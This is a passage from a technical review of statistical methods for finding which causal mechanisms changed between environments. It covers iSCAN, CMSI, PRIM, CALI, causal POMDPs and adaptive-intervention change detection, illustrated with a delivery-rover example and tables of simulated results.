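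Varıcı and colleagues compared CITE with UT-IGSP on simulated linear systems, using 5,000 samples and interventions that shifted the mean of the noise in five variables. With 100 variables, CITE had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.98, compared with 0.93 and 1.00 for UT-IGSP. The methods differed mainly in running time, which was 0.3 seconds for CITE and 61 seconds for UT-IGSP.

A related approach subtracts one environment's covariance matrix from another's. According to *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), this removes the contribution of any hidden common cause that stays the same. The remaining difference can identify the causal strengths if the changes follow sufficiently different patterns across environments.

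### Derivatives of the log density in nonlinear systems

Two methods for nonlinear systems work backwards from effects to causes. Each finds a leaf (a variable that affects none of the others), checks whether its mechanism has changed, removes it and repeats.

Chen, Bello and colleagues (2023), in *iSCAN*, assume that each variable is a nonlinear function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. For a leaf with value x, the logarithm of the joint density then contains x only in the term

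−(x − f(parents))² / 2σ²

The second derivative of this term with respect to x is −1/σ², which is the same for every data point. A variable that affects others also appears inside their functions, so the second derivative with respect to it varies from point to point. In data from a single environment, the variance of the second derivative is therefore zero for leaves and positive for all other variables.

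The key theorem concerns the pooled data. If a leaf's mechanism is the same in all the environments, its second derivative is still constant after pooling, and if the mechanism has changed, it isn't. The algorithm takes two or more datasets and proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate the second derivatives in each environment and in the pooled data.
2. Choose as the leaf the variable whose variance ranks lowest across the environments.
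3. Divide its variance in the pooled data by its smallest variance in any one environment. A large ratio, such as one above 2, marks the variable as changed.
4. Remove the variable and start again with the rest.

If the road closes, the method should first remove delay and mark it as changed, then mark slippage and water depth as unchanged. It doesn't estimate the causal graph, assume faithfulness or require us to know which dataset is the baseline.

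Chen and colleagues simulated systems of 10 to 50 variables, with 500 samples per environment and a fifth of the variables changed. iSCAN had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than all six competing methods. One of these was the attribution method of Budhathoki and colleagues, which needs a causal graph and had to use an estimated one. However, the simulated changes were drastic, with functions changing from sin(x²) in one environment to 4cos(2x² − 3x) in the other. In a second experiment, with 1,000 samples and randomly drawn functions, iSCAN's precision was sometimes lower than that of an older linear method. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the rule for deciding how many variables to mark as changed. When they instead marked the top k variables, where k was the true number of changes, precision was above 80% in most cases.

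The noise assumption is restrictive, because only Gaussian noise has a log density with a constant second derivative. *Identifying Causal Mechanism Shifts Under Additive Models with Arbitrary Noise* (Xia, Cui and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption with a method called CMSI, which regresses each variable on all the others and keeps the residual. For a leaf, the residual is the noise, and the first derivative of the log density depends only on that noise. A second regression can therefore predict the derivative from the residual without error. If the prediction is exact for a leaf in each environment but not in the pooled data, the leaf's mechanism has changed.

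The theorem behind CMSI doesn't cover cases where the function f stays the same and only the noise changes. A variable without parents, such as the weather, has no function of other variables that could change, so a shift to rainier weather falls outside the guarantee. The main simulations in both papers changed only variables with parents, so they didn't test this kind of shift either.

Xia and colleagues tested CMSI with 20 to 50 variables, 200 to 500 samples per environment and six noise distributions. CMSI had the highest F1 score in most settings and did about as well with 200 samples as with 500. It was slightly weaker on large graphs with few arrows. For both methods, computing time grows with the cube of the pooled sample size.

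### How the methods compare

| | UT-IGSP | Mechanism Shift Score | CITE | iSCAN | CMSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Squires and colleagues | Perry and colleagues | Varıcı and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
| Input | A baseline and one or more new datasets | Several environments and an equivalence class | Two covariance matrices | Two or more datasets | Two or more datasets |
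| Learns the graph? | Up to an equivalence class | Yes, given enough sparse changes | No | Only a causal order | No |
| Relations | Any, with a suitable test | Any, with a suitable test | Linear | Nonlinear, Gaussian noise | Nonlinear, any noise |
| Main weakness | Changes that cancel out | Dense changes | Changes in causal strength alone | Other kinds of noise | Changes in noise alone |
| Samples per dataset in tests | 1,000–5,000 | 500 | 5,000 | 500–1,000 | 200–500 |
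| Accuracy on changed sets | Precision 0.93, recall 1.00 | Tested on arrows only | Precision 0.94, recall 0.98 | Best F1 of seven methods | Best F1 of six methods in most settings |

The accuracy figures come from different simulations, each suited to the method it was used to introduce. CITE did very well on linear data but was among the worst methods in Xia and colleagues' nonlinear tests. An operator who doesn't know the graph often doesn't know whether the relations are linear either, and so risks choosing the wrong method. The choice is easier for the rover's original yes/no variables. iSCAN and CMSI need continuous data and CITE needs linear relations, which leaves UT-IGSP and the Mechanism Shift Score, used with tests that compare rates.

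Few real datasets come with a known set of changed mechanisms. Chen and colleagues, using iSCAN, and Xia and colleagues, using CMSI, both analysed gene activity in ovarian cancer patients, whom the original researchers had grouped by length of survival. iSCAN flagged the genes BIRC3 and PRKAR2B, while CMSI flagged BIRC3 and FAS. Earlier cancer research makes all three plausible, but nobody knows which mechanisms differ between the groups.

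## Identifying the change from a few observations

Most of the methods for unknown graphs need hundreds or thousands of records from each environment. A rover that has just arrived in a new city has only a handful. That can be enough if the model it learned in training is good, because most of that model is still correct and the new data only have to show which part has changed.

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, support this by counting parameters. Suppose a cause and its effect can each take N values, and only the distribution of the cause has changed. A model that runs from cause to effect has to re-estimate N − 1 probabilities, while a backwards model has to re-estimate N² − 1, because all of its probabilities change. If N is ten, the first model re-estimates 9 probabilities and the second re-estimates 99.

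### Scoring candidate changes by likelihood

If an operator knows which changes are possible and what each would do, they can calculate how probable the new data are under each candidate. Suppose the rover slips on dry ground and arrives late:

| Candidate | P(dry) | P(slip, dry ground) | P(late, after a slip) | Product | Relative to training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.064 | 1 |
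| A: rainier | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.024 | 0.375 |
| B: worn tyres | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.192 | 3 |
| C: closed road | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.064 | 1 |

The delivery is three times as likely under B as under training, because only the slip rate differs between the two and the other factors cancel, leaving a ratio of 0.3/0.1. By Bayes' rule, the operator multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. Three such deliveries multiply the odds by 3³ = 27. If the operator initially considered worn tyres a tenth as likely as no change, the odds for worn tyres are now 2.7 to 1.

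Three such deliveries in a row would be unusual, however, with a probability of 0.7% even in B. The most common delivery in B is on dry ground without a slip, and each of these multiplies the odds for B by 0.78. As with CUSUM, the usual delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average evidence per delivery, which is the KL divergence between the two environments. Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20 = 3.0 nats of evidence, where the nat is the unit for natural logarithms.

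| True environment | Nats per delivery against no change | Deliveries for 20 to 1 against no change | Nats per delivery against the other two changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: rainier | 0.583 | about 5 | 0.68 (B), 0.81 (C) |
| B: worn tyres | 0.139 | about 22 | 0.67 (A), 0.37 (C) |
| C: closed road | 0.419 | about 7 | 0.95 (A), 0.53 (B) |

"No change" is always the hardest alternative to rule out, because it differs from the truth in one mechanism and the other candidates differ in two. If a reliable alarm has already ruled out "no change", an operator can therefore tell the three changes apart sooner than the third column indicates.

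These are averages, and small samples can vary widely around them. After 22 deliveries in B, the evidence still favours "no change" about one time in eight. Dry deliveries give almost twice as much evidence about the tyres as wet ones (0.154 nats against 0.082), so an agent that can choose its route can diagnose the change faster by choosing dry ones.

### When the candidates are not known in advance

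The calculation assumes that the operator has listed the possible changes and knows the exact probabilities that each would produce. This is a strong assumption for an environment the rover has never visited.

Suppose the operator suspects the tyres but doesn't know the new slip rate on dry ground. A standard Bayesian solution is to average the likelihood over all rates from 0 to 1. After 20 dry deliveries with 6 slips, the odds for a rate of exactly 0.3 against the training rate of 0.1 are 22 to 1. Averaging over all rates reduces the odds to 5 to 1, because most of those rates fit the data badly. About 30 dry deliveries with 9 slips would bring the odds back to 20 to 1.

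A longer list of candidates also requires more evidence. If any one of 100 mechanisms could have changed, each gets a hundredth of the prior probability, and it takes another ln 100 = 4.6 nats of evidence to make up for that, or 33 more deliveries in B. If two mechanisms changed, there are 4,950 possible pairs, and the extra evidence needed is 8.5 nats. If any subset could have changed, it is 69 nats. The evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a long list is manageable, but diagnosis from a few observations depends on changes being sparse.

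The most serious problem arises when the list of candidates omits the true change. Suppose the weather is rainier and the rover also has new tyres, but the operator considers only A, B and C. The odds for A against no change reach 20 to 1 after about five deliveries and keep rising, so the operator would correctly identify the change in weather but miss the tyres. Likelihood ratios only compare the candidates with one another, so the operator should also check whether the best candidate fits the data well.

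### Early methods: worst fit and adaptation speed

Without a list of candidates, one shortcut is to find the variable that the training model now predicts worst. Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions*, used it as one step in learning a causal graph. Their method draws a small sample from the changed system, computes the average log-likelihood of each variable given its parents, and selects the variable whose fit has deteriorated most. For the rover, the average log loss (the negative of the log-likelihood) would rise by these amounts, in nats:

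| Environment | Wet ground | Slips | Lateness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: rainier | **0.69** | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B: worn tyres | 0 | **0.35** | 0.04 |
| C: closed road | 0 | 0 | **0.72** |

The shortcut finds the right variable each time. But in A, as with the prediction-error alarm, the fit for slips also gets worse even though the tyres haven't changed. In a larger system, the fit could worsen most for a variable whose mechanism hasn't changed.

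In simulations, Ke and colleagues' method picked the right variable 95% of the time with three variables, 93% with four, 85% with five and 71% with eight. Guessing would be right 33% of the time with three variables and 12.5% with eight. The test was fairly easy, since exactly one mechanism changed at a time and its new probabilities were random. The paper's text describes choosing the variable whose fit has worsened most, but the pseudocode chooses the one with the worst fit, which would favour variables that were always hard to predict.

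Bengio and colleagues instead used the speed of learning as a signal. They trained two models of the same pair of variables, one running from cause to effect and the other from effect to cause, then changed the distribution of the cause and let both models learn from new examples. Both eventually fitted the new data equally well, but the causal model did so from fewer examples. In 10,000 runs with ten-valued variables, the difference in fit was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples, so small samples are the most informative for telling the two models apart.

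The backwards model can sometimes adapt faster than the causal model. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* traces this to a gap in the parameter-counting argument. The standard bounds on how fast such models learn depend mainly on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many there are. When the cause changes, the squared distance is at least K times as large for the backwards model, where K is the number of values each variable can take. When the effect changes, the backwards model can have the shorter distance, as it did in some experiments with 20-valued variables where the effect's new mechanism ignored the cause. The causal model was still faster when averaged over an equal mix of the two kinds of change, but an agent that doesn't know which kind has occurred can't rely on speed alone.

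*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reports that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other modular models, but that the causal models' updates were concentrated in the modules for the changed mechanisms. Which modules have to update is therefore probably a better sign of which mechanisms changed than how quickly the model adapts.

### A network trained on simulated faults

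Lohse, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *PRIM*, train a neural network to do the likelihood comparison in advance. Their problem is root cause analysis, which means finding the changed mechanisms responsible for an observed symptom, such as a slow website. In principle, the answer is a posterior probability for each possible set of root causes, averaged over every causal graph and every set of mechanisms that could explain the data. That average is far too large to compute directly, so the network learns to approximate it from simulated examples:

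1. Draw a random sparse graph and random mechanisms, and simulate normal data.
2. Change one to three mechanisms. A change can rescale a variable, shift it, fix it at a constant or make it noisier.
3. Simulate anomalous data and mark one affected variable as the symptom.
4. Train the network to predict which mechanisms changed.

Training the large version on data from 1.92 million simulated systems took about 77 hours on eight GPUs. Diagnosing a new system then takes a single pass through the network, which runs in about an eighth of a second on a laptop processor. The user supplies normal data, anomalous data and the symptom, but no graph.

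Lohse and colleagues tested PRIM on simulated systems of up to 100 variables, with 100 normal and 10 anomalous samples. It ranked the true root cause first more often than all the competing methods, including some that were given the true graph. The systems resembled its training data, which favours PRIM. They also tested a smaller version on systems of 3 to 10 variables whose equations were sine waves, a type absent from its training data. From one anomalous sample, it ranked the right variable first about 45% of the time, and additional training on such systems raised this to 70%.

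The results on more realistic data were mixed. PetShop is a demonstration cloud application with about 44 services and deliberately injected faults. Each fault provides only five anomalous snapshots. PRIM ranked the true cause in the top three 79% of the time and first 46% of the time. A simple ranking by correlation placed it in the top three about as often (78%) but first more often (65%). The comparison is rough because Lohse and colleagues took the correlation figures from an earlier paper, and the fractions suggest that the two evaluations covered different numbers of incidents.

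CausRCA is a partly simulated factory system, with an average of 123 anomalous samples per run. Methods are scored by MAP@3, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the true causes rank in the top three. PRIM scored 0.27 on the whole system, slightly above the other methods that had no graph. On smaller subsystems it scored 0.62, compared with 0.75 for BARO, which simply ranks variables by how far they deviate from normal. A method that used the known graph scored 0.77 on the whole system. PRIM can't use a graph even when the operator has one, which is a drawback for a system as well understood as the rover.

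The design has other limitations. The simulations have no hidden common causes or feedback loops. Lohse and colleagues also set the minimum strength of most simulated changes so that a two-sample test would detect them about nine times out of ten, so the network is trained on few subtle changes. Its scores always add up to one across the variables, so it identifies a cause even if nothing has changed. It therefore still needs a separate alarm to detect whether a change has occurred.

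### Diagnosis from one anomalous observation

A single yes/no record can't be very strong evidence. The most informative event for the rover is a late delivery without a slip, which multiplies the odds for C by only five. A continuous measurement can be much stronger evidence. If slippage is ten standard deviations above its normal level, one delivery is enough to show that something is wrong, and it may also be enough to show which mechanism has changed.

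Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, provide a theoretical basis for this. They define the anomaly score of an observation as the number of bits by which it can be compressed beyond what its normal distribution would lead us to expect. If the mechanisms are independent of one another, the score of a whole record is the sum of one score per mechanism, up to a constant:

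score(x₁, …, xₙ) = score(x₁ | its parents) + … + score(xₙ | its parents)

Weak anomalies therefore do not cause strong ones. If only one mechanism is anomalous, no variable's own score can be much higher than that mechanism's score. No algorithm can compute the ideal score exactly, but for linear systems with Gaussian noise it roughly corresponds to the square of the z-score, which is a variable's distance from its expected value, measured in standard deviations.

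Scoring mechanisms can give a different answer from scoring variables. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with three variables:

X₂ = 2X₁ + noise

X₃ = X₁ − X₂ + noise

X₁ and the two noise terms all have variance 1. Suppose a fault raises X₂ by 10. The normal variance of X₂ is 5, so its squared z-score is about 100/5 = 20. X₃ falls by 10 and has a variance of 3, so its squared z-score is about 33. (The paper gives the variances as 3 and 2, but the conclusion is the same.) An operator looking for the most unusual variable would blame X₃. But X₂ has a squared z-score of 100 given X₁, while X₃ is exactly the value predicted from its parents.

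Their only experiment was a toy test with a chain of four variables, in which one variable's ten-digit noise term lost all but one of its digits. A standard compression algorithm identified that variable in all 100 runs, even though none of the variables looked unusual on its own. They describe the paper as purely conceptual and don't test the method on real data.

*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) gives a practical method for finding root causes in linear systems from one anomalous observation. The causal graph can be unknown and can contain feedback loops. The method estimates the precision matrix from normal data and multiplies it by the anomalous observation. In the product, only the root causes and their parents have extreme values.

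The linear version of the rover from the previous section shows how this works. All causal strengths and noise variances are 1, and a fault has added 10 to slippage. Leaving out the ordinary noise, we get:

| | Water depth | Slippage | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deviation from normal | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| After multiplying by the precision matrix | −10 | 10 | 0 |

Delay was unusual only because slippage was, so it is no longer extreme after the multiplication. Water depth becomes extreme because it is a parent of slippage, but its original reading was normal, so the method discards it. Only slippage is extreme in both rows. With a single root cause and no feedback loops, this always singles out the root cause, provided that the fault is large enough and the precision matrix is accurate. If there are loops, the method may also keep parents of the root cause that lie on a loop with it.

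"One observation" refers only to the anomalous data. Schkoda and Janzing's simulations also used ten normal samples per variable, so a system of 100 variables had 1,000. For 50 variables without loops, their method was about as accurate as an earlier one that searches through possible orders of the variables. It was more accurate for 100 variables and whenever there were loops. With 100 variables, its fastest version took under two seconds on average, while the older method took more than three hours.

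The best test of single-observation diagnosis on real data used one sample from each of 57 patients with rare inherited diseases and 364 samples from healthy people. Each sample had activity measurements for almost 20,000 genes. The new method and the older one both ranked the true cause clearly higher than did methods that look for the most abnormal gene. On most of the cloud-computing data, however, the new method did about as well as ranking variables by each variable's z-score.

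The method did badly on simulated discrete data. Schkoda and Janzing measured how often the true cause ranked in the top one, two, three, four and five, then averaged the five rates. The method scored 0.19 with ten variables and at most 0.09 with fifty, so it would be a poor choice for the rover's yes/no records.

The method also depends on a prompt alarm. Schkoda and Janzing repeated some tests as if the operator had noticed the fault a minute late, which put 60 anomalous samples into the "normal" data. For disk faults in a train-booking application, the method's score fell from 1.00 to 0.01, while BARO's stayed at about 0.9. This is a serious weakness, because most of the alarms described earlier take time to go off. An operator could reduce the risk by leaving the most recent data out of the normal set.

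### Faulty sensor or changed process

An operator who knows which variable is responsible may still not know whether the process has changed or the sensor is wrong. In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) separate these cases by giving each variable a true value and a recorded value. A measurement anomaly changes only the recorded value, while a mechanistic anomaly changes the true value, so it can affect every variable downstream.

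Suppose the rover's log shows a slip on dry ground, and the operator considers a sensor fault and a real slip caused by a new fault equally likely. After a real slip, the rover arrives late with probability 0.8. If the sensor is faulty, the reading is meaningless, so the probability is the usual 0.17 for dry ground. If the rover arrives late, a real slip is 4.7 times as likely as a sensor fault (0.8/0.17). If it arrives on time, a sensor fault is about 4 times as likely as a real slip (0.83/0.2).

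This works only for variables that affect something else in the data. If the log shows an unusually late arrival, the rover may have been late or its clock may be wrong, and the arrival time affects no other recorded variable that could show which. Suhr and colleagues point out that more data on the same variables would not resolve this. The operator would need another measurement, such as the customer's own record of the arrival time.

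Their algorithm, CALI, applies the same reasoning to whole datasets. It takes a known or estimated graph and starts by assuming every record is normal. It then marks a value as a measurement or mechanistic anomaly only if the gain in likelihood outweighs a penalty for adding another anomaly. For a measurement anomaly, it averages over the possible true values. CALI doesn't need a clean training set, but it assumes anomalies are rare.

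The main simulations used 2,000 records of 15 variables, with anomalies in 10% of them. CALI was the best method at finding the root causes when it had the true graph, and did almost as well with an estimated graph. Suhr and colleagues also tested it on real measurements from Causal Chambers, laboratory devices built to have known causal relations. With the true graph and changes of medium strength, it found 90% of the root causes. With an estimated graph it did less well, and a method that ignored causal structure beat it when the changes were strong. On protein data with weaker changes, every method did poorly. The mechanistic anomalies in these tests came from real experiments, but the researchers created the measurement errors by replacing individual values.

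They also ran CALI on 5,000 New York taxi trips. One trip had a recorded distance of 9.4 miles, although it lasted 12 seconds and the pick-up and drop-off points were almost identical. CALI classified the distance as a measurement error. It classified a $52 fare for a 1.8-mile trip as a mechanistic anomaly, and the trip's records showed that the flat fare for Kennedy Airport applied. Both explanations are convincing, but the researchers selected these examples from the cases where CALI was most confident, and there are no correct labels for checking the rest.

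A false sensor reading is harder to tell from a real slip when the agent acts on its sensor readings. CALI assumes that a recorded value affects nothing else. But if the rover slows down whenever its sensor reports a slip, a false reading will make it late, just as a real slip would, so a late arrival no longer shows that the slip was real.

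## Agents that act while identifying the change

An agent that acts on its readings can hide the source of a change, but its actions can also expose changes that passive observation would miss. Wibowo and colleagues give an example with two positions, left and right. Originally, 70% of runs begin on the left and the camera is accurate. After the change, 70% begin on the right and the camera image is mirrored. The first image shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so neither change can be detected from the first image alone. But when the agent moves right after the change, the image shows it moving left.

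That move proves that something has changed, but not what. The agent would see the same images if the steering had been reversed and the camera and starting positions were as before. Reversed steering requires only one changed mechanism, while the true explanation requires two, so an agent that assumes sparse changes would choose the wrong explanation. A working compass would distinguish the two explanations, because it would show the agent moving right if the camera has changed and left if the steering has.

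### What each probe can show

A probe is an action an agent takes to learn about its environment rather than to advance its task. The rover's simplest probe is its choice of road. It could also have a technician lift it over bad patches so it never slips. The table shows the average evidence per delivery, in nats, for each change over "no change".

| True environment | No probe | Choose a dry road | Choose a wet road | Prevent slips |
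| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: rainier | 0.583 | 0 | 0 | 0.583 |
| B: worn tyres | 0.139 | 0.154 | 0.082 | 0 |
| C: closed road | 0.419 | 0.460 | 0.255 | 0.511 |

A probe that sets a variable gives no evidence about the mechanism that normally determines that variable. A rover that always picks a dry road can't tell from its deliveries that the weather has become rainier, and one that never slips can't learn about its tyres. No single probe is best for all three changes, so the right probe depends on which change has occurred, and the agent doesn't yet know that.

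Choosing dry roads provides only about 10% more evidence of worn tyres than not probing, because four in five deliveries are on dry ground anyway. If the city were also rainier and 70% of the ground were wet, not probing would provide 0.104 nats and choosing dry roads would help more.

The best road can also depend on the direction of the change. Suppose the rover has new tyres, which lower its slip rate from 0.5 to 0.24 on wet ground and from 0.1 to 0.04 on dry ground. A wet delivery then provides 0.142 nats of evidence and a dry one 0.025, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 21 wet deliveries or 118 dry ones. The rover's old model predicts that 45% of wet deliveries will be late, compared with 17% of dry ones, which amounts to about six extra late arrivals over 21 wet deliveries. With the new tyres, the true number is about three. A rover that avoids wet roads because of its old model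 may take a very long time to discover that the model is wrong.

### Planning with a belief about the shift

Ceriscioli and Mohan provide a framework for deciding when such a probe is worthwhile. In their causal POMDP, the state is a list of variables, and each variable has its own mechanism, which can depend on the agent's action. A distribution shift is an intervention on one or more of these mechanisms. The agent doesn't know which shift has occurred, so it keeps a joint belief b(s, σ), the probability that the state is s and the shift is σ.

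After the agent takes action a and observes o, the new belief is

b′(s′, σ) = [O(s′, o) / P(o | a, b)] × Σₛ b(s, σ) × ∏ᵢ Tᵢ(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ; σ)

Here s′ is a possible new state with values v₁ to vₙ, and Tᵢ is the mechanism of variable i under the shift σ. The action is one of the parents. The sum is over all possible previous states. O(s′, o) is 1 if the new state fits the observation and 0 if it doesn't, and dividing by P(o | a, b) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

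If the rover can observe the ground, it updates its probabilities using the likelihood comparison from the previous section, with the chosen action included. Suppose it gives worn tyres a probability of 10% and divides the rest between "no change", rain and a closed road. It then chooses a dry road. A slip raises the probability of worn tyres to 25%, and a delivery without a slip lowers it to 8%.

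The agent needs a joint belief about the state and the shift because learning about one can change how likely the other is. Suppose the moisture sensor is broken and the rover considers "no change" and worn tyres equally likely. After a slip, the probability of worn tyres rises to 68%. If the rover then learned that the ground had been dry, the probability would rise to 75%; if the ground had been wet, it would fall to 58%. Separate beliefs about the ground and the tyres could not represent this dependence.

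### Why planning keeps its structure

Ceriscioli and Mohan's main theorem is that, for a finite planning horizon, the value function remains piecewise linear and convex when the shift is unknown. The value function gives the highest expected reward the agent can obtain from each possible belief.

For example, suppose the operator is planning the next 100 deliveries and deciding whether to buy new tyres. The operator gives probability p to environment B and 1 − p to "no change". New tyres cost as much as 7 late deliveries, and a reliable inspection costs as much as 1.

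| Plan | Expected cost, in late deliveries | Best when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the tyres | 22.6 + 14p | p is below 0.14 |
| Inspect them, and replace them if worn | 23.6 + 7p | p is between 0.14 and 0.86 |
| Replace them at once | 29.6 | p is above 0.86 |

Each plan's cost is a straight line in p, because p only sets the weights in an average. At each p, the operator chooses the plan with the lowest line. If we count rewards instead of costs, the operator chooses the highest line, and the best plan's reward is a convex function of p made of straight pieces. Many POMDP planners store these pieces, so in principle they also apply when the shift is unknown.

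Ceriscioli and Mohan cite earlier work showing that some kinds of uncertainty about the transition rule destroy this property. It holds here because the agent gives every possible shift a probability, so the unknown shift acts like another hidden state variable that never changes. This makes the theorem less surprising, and the method is still difficult to apply in practice. With twenty variables, there are about a million possible sets of changed variables, each with many possible new probabilities. If the shifts form a continuous range, each stored piece is a function over that range rather than a finite list of numbers. The paper includes no experiments to show how large a problem the method could handle.

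The agent also probes only when the result could improve its reward. In the example, the operator doesn't inspect the tyres if p is 0.05, because the inspection would lower the expected reward. An operator who wants a diagnosis for another reason, such as warning the owners of other rovers, would have to include that goal in the reward.

### Two interventions with the same result

Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a shift as a random remapping, which sometimes replaces the value the old mechanism would have produced. Their coin example shows that two different remappings can produce the same new mechanism, so the agent's belief may never converge on one of them.

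In training, the probability of a slip on wet ground, P(S | wet), is 0.5. One remapping keeps every slip and turns half of the non-slips into slips. Another turns every non-slip into a slip and half of the slips into non-slips. Both raise the slip rate on wet ground to 0.75. If the same remapping also applies on dry ground, an agent can tell them apart by probing there, because the first gives a slip rate of 0.55 and the second 0.95.

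The probe fails if the remapping can differ between wet and dry ground. The formal definition uses a single matrix of probabilities for each intervention, but the proof that a remapping can reach any new mechanism lets the matrix depend on the parents' values. Environment B can only be described with this second kind of matrix, since no single matrix raises the slip rate from 0.5 to 0.7 on wet ground and from 0.1 to 0.3 on dry ground. Two different remappings can then give the same slip rates on both wet and dry ground, so no delivery can distinguish them. This doesn't affect the agent's planning, but an operator may be unsure what physically happened.

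### Choosing interventions to speed up an alarm

Acting can also help before anyone knows that a change has occurred. In *Quickest Causal Change Point Detection by Adaptive Intervention*, Xu and Zhang (2025) study a monitor that can set one variable to a chosen value at each step. They assume a linear system with Gaussian noise, a known causal graph and known parameters before the change. One parameter changes at an unknown time.

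Which intervention helps depends on the kind of change:

- If a variable's average or noise variance has changed, no intervention makes the change easier to detect, and setting that variable hides it.
- If the strength of an arrow from j to k has changed, setting k hides the change. Setting a variable that is neither k, j nor a cause of j makes no difference.
- The best choice for a changed arrow is to set j, the variable where the arrow starts, to an extreme value.

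In the last case, the average of k moves by Δc, where Δ is the change in the arrow's strength and c is the value chosen for j. The evidence per observation is Δ²c²/2σ², where σ² is the variance of k's noise. (The paper's own formula adds a constant of one half, which can't be right because the evidence must be zero when nothing has changed.)

In the linear version of the rover, suppose worn tyres raise the effect of water depth on slippage from 1 to 1.1. We measure depth as a deviation from its average, with a variance of 1. Without intervention, each delivery provides 0.005 nats of evidence. With a threshold of 6.9, which allows about one false alarm per thousand deliveries, the expected delay is about 1,400 deliveries. If the operator sends the rover through water 10 units deeper than average, each delivery provides 0.5 nats and the delay falls to about 14 deliveries. This assumes the linear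 relation holds in water that deep, where a real rover might stall.

The monitor doesn't know in advance which arrow will change. Xu and Zhang first compute a value for each variable, chosen so that whichever arrow changes, setting the variable at its start gives the most evidence. The monitor then works as follows:

1. During an initial window, choose interventions at random, including the option of doing nothing.
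2. From the most recent window of data, estimate how much evidence each intervention would provide, and usually choose the best.
3. At some scheduled steps, choose at random again, in case the estimates are wrong.
4. Add up the evidence as CUSUM does, and raise an alarm when the total passes the threshold.

The first version, Multi-AI, estimates how all the variables vary together and needs a window that grows with the square of the number of variables. The second, Max-AI, keeps a separate total for each variable and needs a much shorter window, but it assumes that only one arrow has changed. Its alarm also helps identify that arrow, because the variable whose total crosses the threshold is probably at the arrow's end and the intervention Max-AI has settled on is probably at its start.

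For a single change, both versions approach the shortest possible delay as false alarms become very rare and the windows grow. In simulations with 4, 6 and 12 variables and 1,000 runs per setting, each version had a shorter average delay than the same detector with random interventions or none. Max-AI was much faster than Multi-AI when the window was short, and the gap narrowed with longer windows. When several arrows changed at once, Multi-AI was the fastest and Max-AI second. The ranking was similar in two case studies with causal models from published ecology and psychology research. The comparisons measured only delay, not how often the partial diagnosis would be right.

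The method also has a drawback that the delays don't measure. It keeps intervening for as long as it monitors, so the rover would have to drive into deep water regularly even if its tyres never wore out. Xu and Zhang leave the trade-off between these repeated interventions and a faster alarm to future work. Waiting for an ordinary alarm and probing afterwards may often be less disruptive.

An agent that probes after an alarm also needs a rule for when to stop. *FOCUS* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) provides one for a related problem, learning a linear causal model from scratch. At each step, the algorithm finds the alternative that is hardest to distinguish from its current best model and favours interventions that would separate the two. It stops when the evidence reaches a chosen confidence level. Xu and Zhang prove that it only needs to consider interventions at the two ends of each variable's allowed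 range. The algorithm isn't designed to detect changes, but the same approach could suit diagnosis. For example, a rover whose best current explanation is a change in its tyres would choose dry roads until "no change" was no longer plausible.

### Learned change factors in reinforcement learning

An older line of work gives a reinforcement-learning agent a small set of numbers, called change factors, that describe how its current environment differs from others. *AdaRL* learns one model for several source environments. The model has separate factors for changes in the state transitions, the observations and the reward, and a graph showing which variables each factor affects. The policy takes the factors as input. In a new environment, the agent estimates only the factors and leaves the rest of the model and the policy fixed.

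The authors tested this on Cartpole, a simulated task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They changed gravity or the cart's mass and allowed 50 samples from the new environment. The table gives average scores over 30 runs.

| Change | No adaptation | Best competing method | AdaRL | Trained entirely in the new environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gravity, within the training range | 1,099 | 1,647 | 2,218 | 2,486 |
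| Gravity, outside the range | 205 | 435 | 508 | 694 |
| Mass, within the range | 749 | 2,140 | 2,260 | 2,678 |
| Mass, outside the range | 371 | 973 | 1,002 | 1,406 |

AdaRL reached 84% to 89% of the full-training score within the range and 71% to 73% outside it. The scores varied a lot between runs, and some of its leads over the best competitor are small. A version without the graph did worse in every row, so knowing which variables each factor affects seems to help. The 50 samples cover only the final step, since the model had already been trained on 10,000 trials of 40 steps from each source environment.

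AdaRL proves that if the agent observes the full state, the data determine which state variables' mechanisms have changed and whether the reward has changed. The proof also assumes faithfulness and unlimited data. The Cartpole scores don't test this result directly, because an agent can score well with factors that describe the change only roughly. The factors are also limited to the kinds of change that occurred during training. If no road had ever closed in the source cities, the rover would have no factor for a closed road.

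In *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022) extended this approach to environments that keep changing. Their method, FANS-RL, also learns how the change factors develop over time. They prove a similar result: even if nobody observes the factors, the data determine which state variables they affect and whether the reward changes, but not how the factors influence one another.

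The proof assumes that no variable affects another within the same time step, so the rover's log would need to record wet ground, slips and lateness in successive steps. The method also assumes that sudden changes happen at specified times, which removes much of the detection problem a deployed agent would face.

On a task in which a robot arm inserts a peg at a target that moves between episodes, FANS-RL achieved an average return of 18.01, compared with 12.45 for the next best method. The agent worked from camera images, which the identification guarantee doesn't cover. Feng and colleagues also checked the learned factors in a simulated running robot whose target speed kept changing. Factors from episodes with similar target speeds were almost identical, and they differed more when the speeds were further apart. The check used only ten time steps and a change that the researchers had introduced,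 but it suggests that the factors tracked a real change in the environment. Removing the separate factors and graph reduced performance more than removing any other part of the method.

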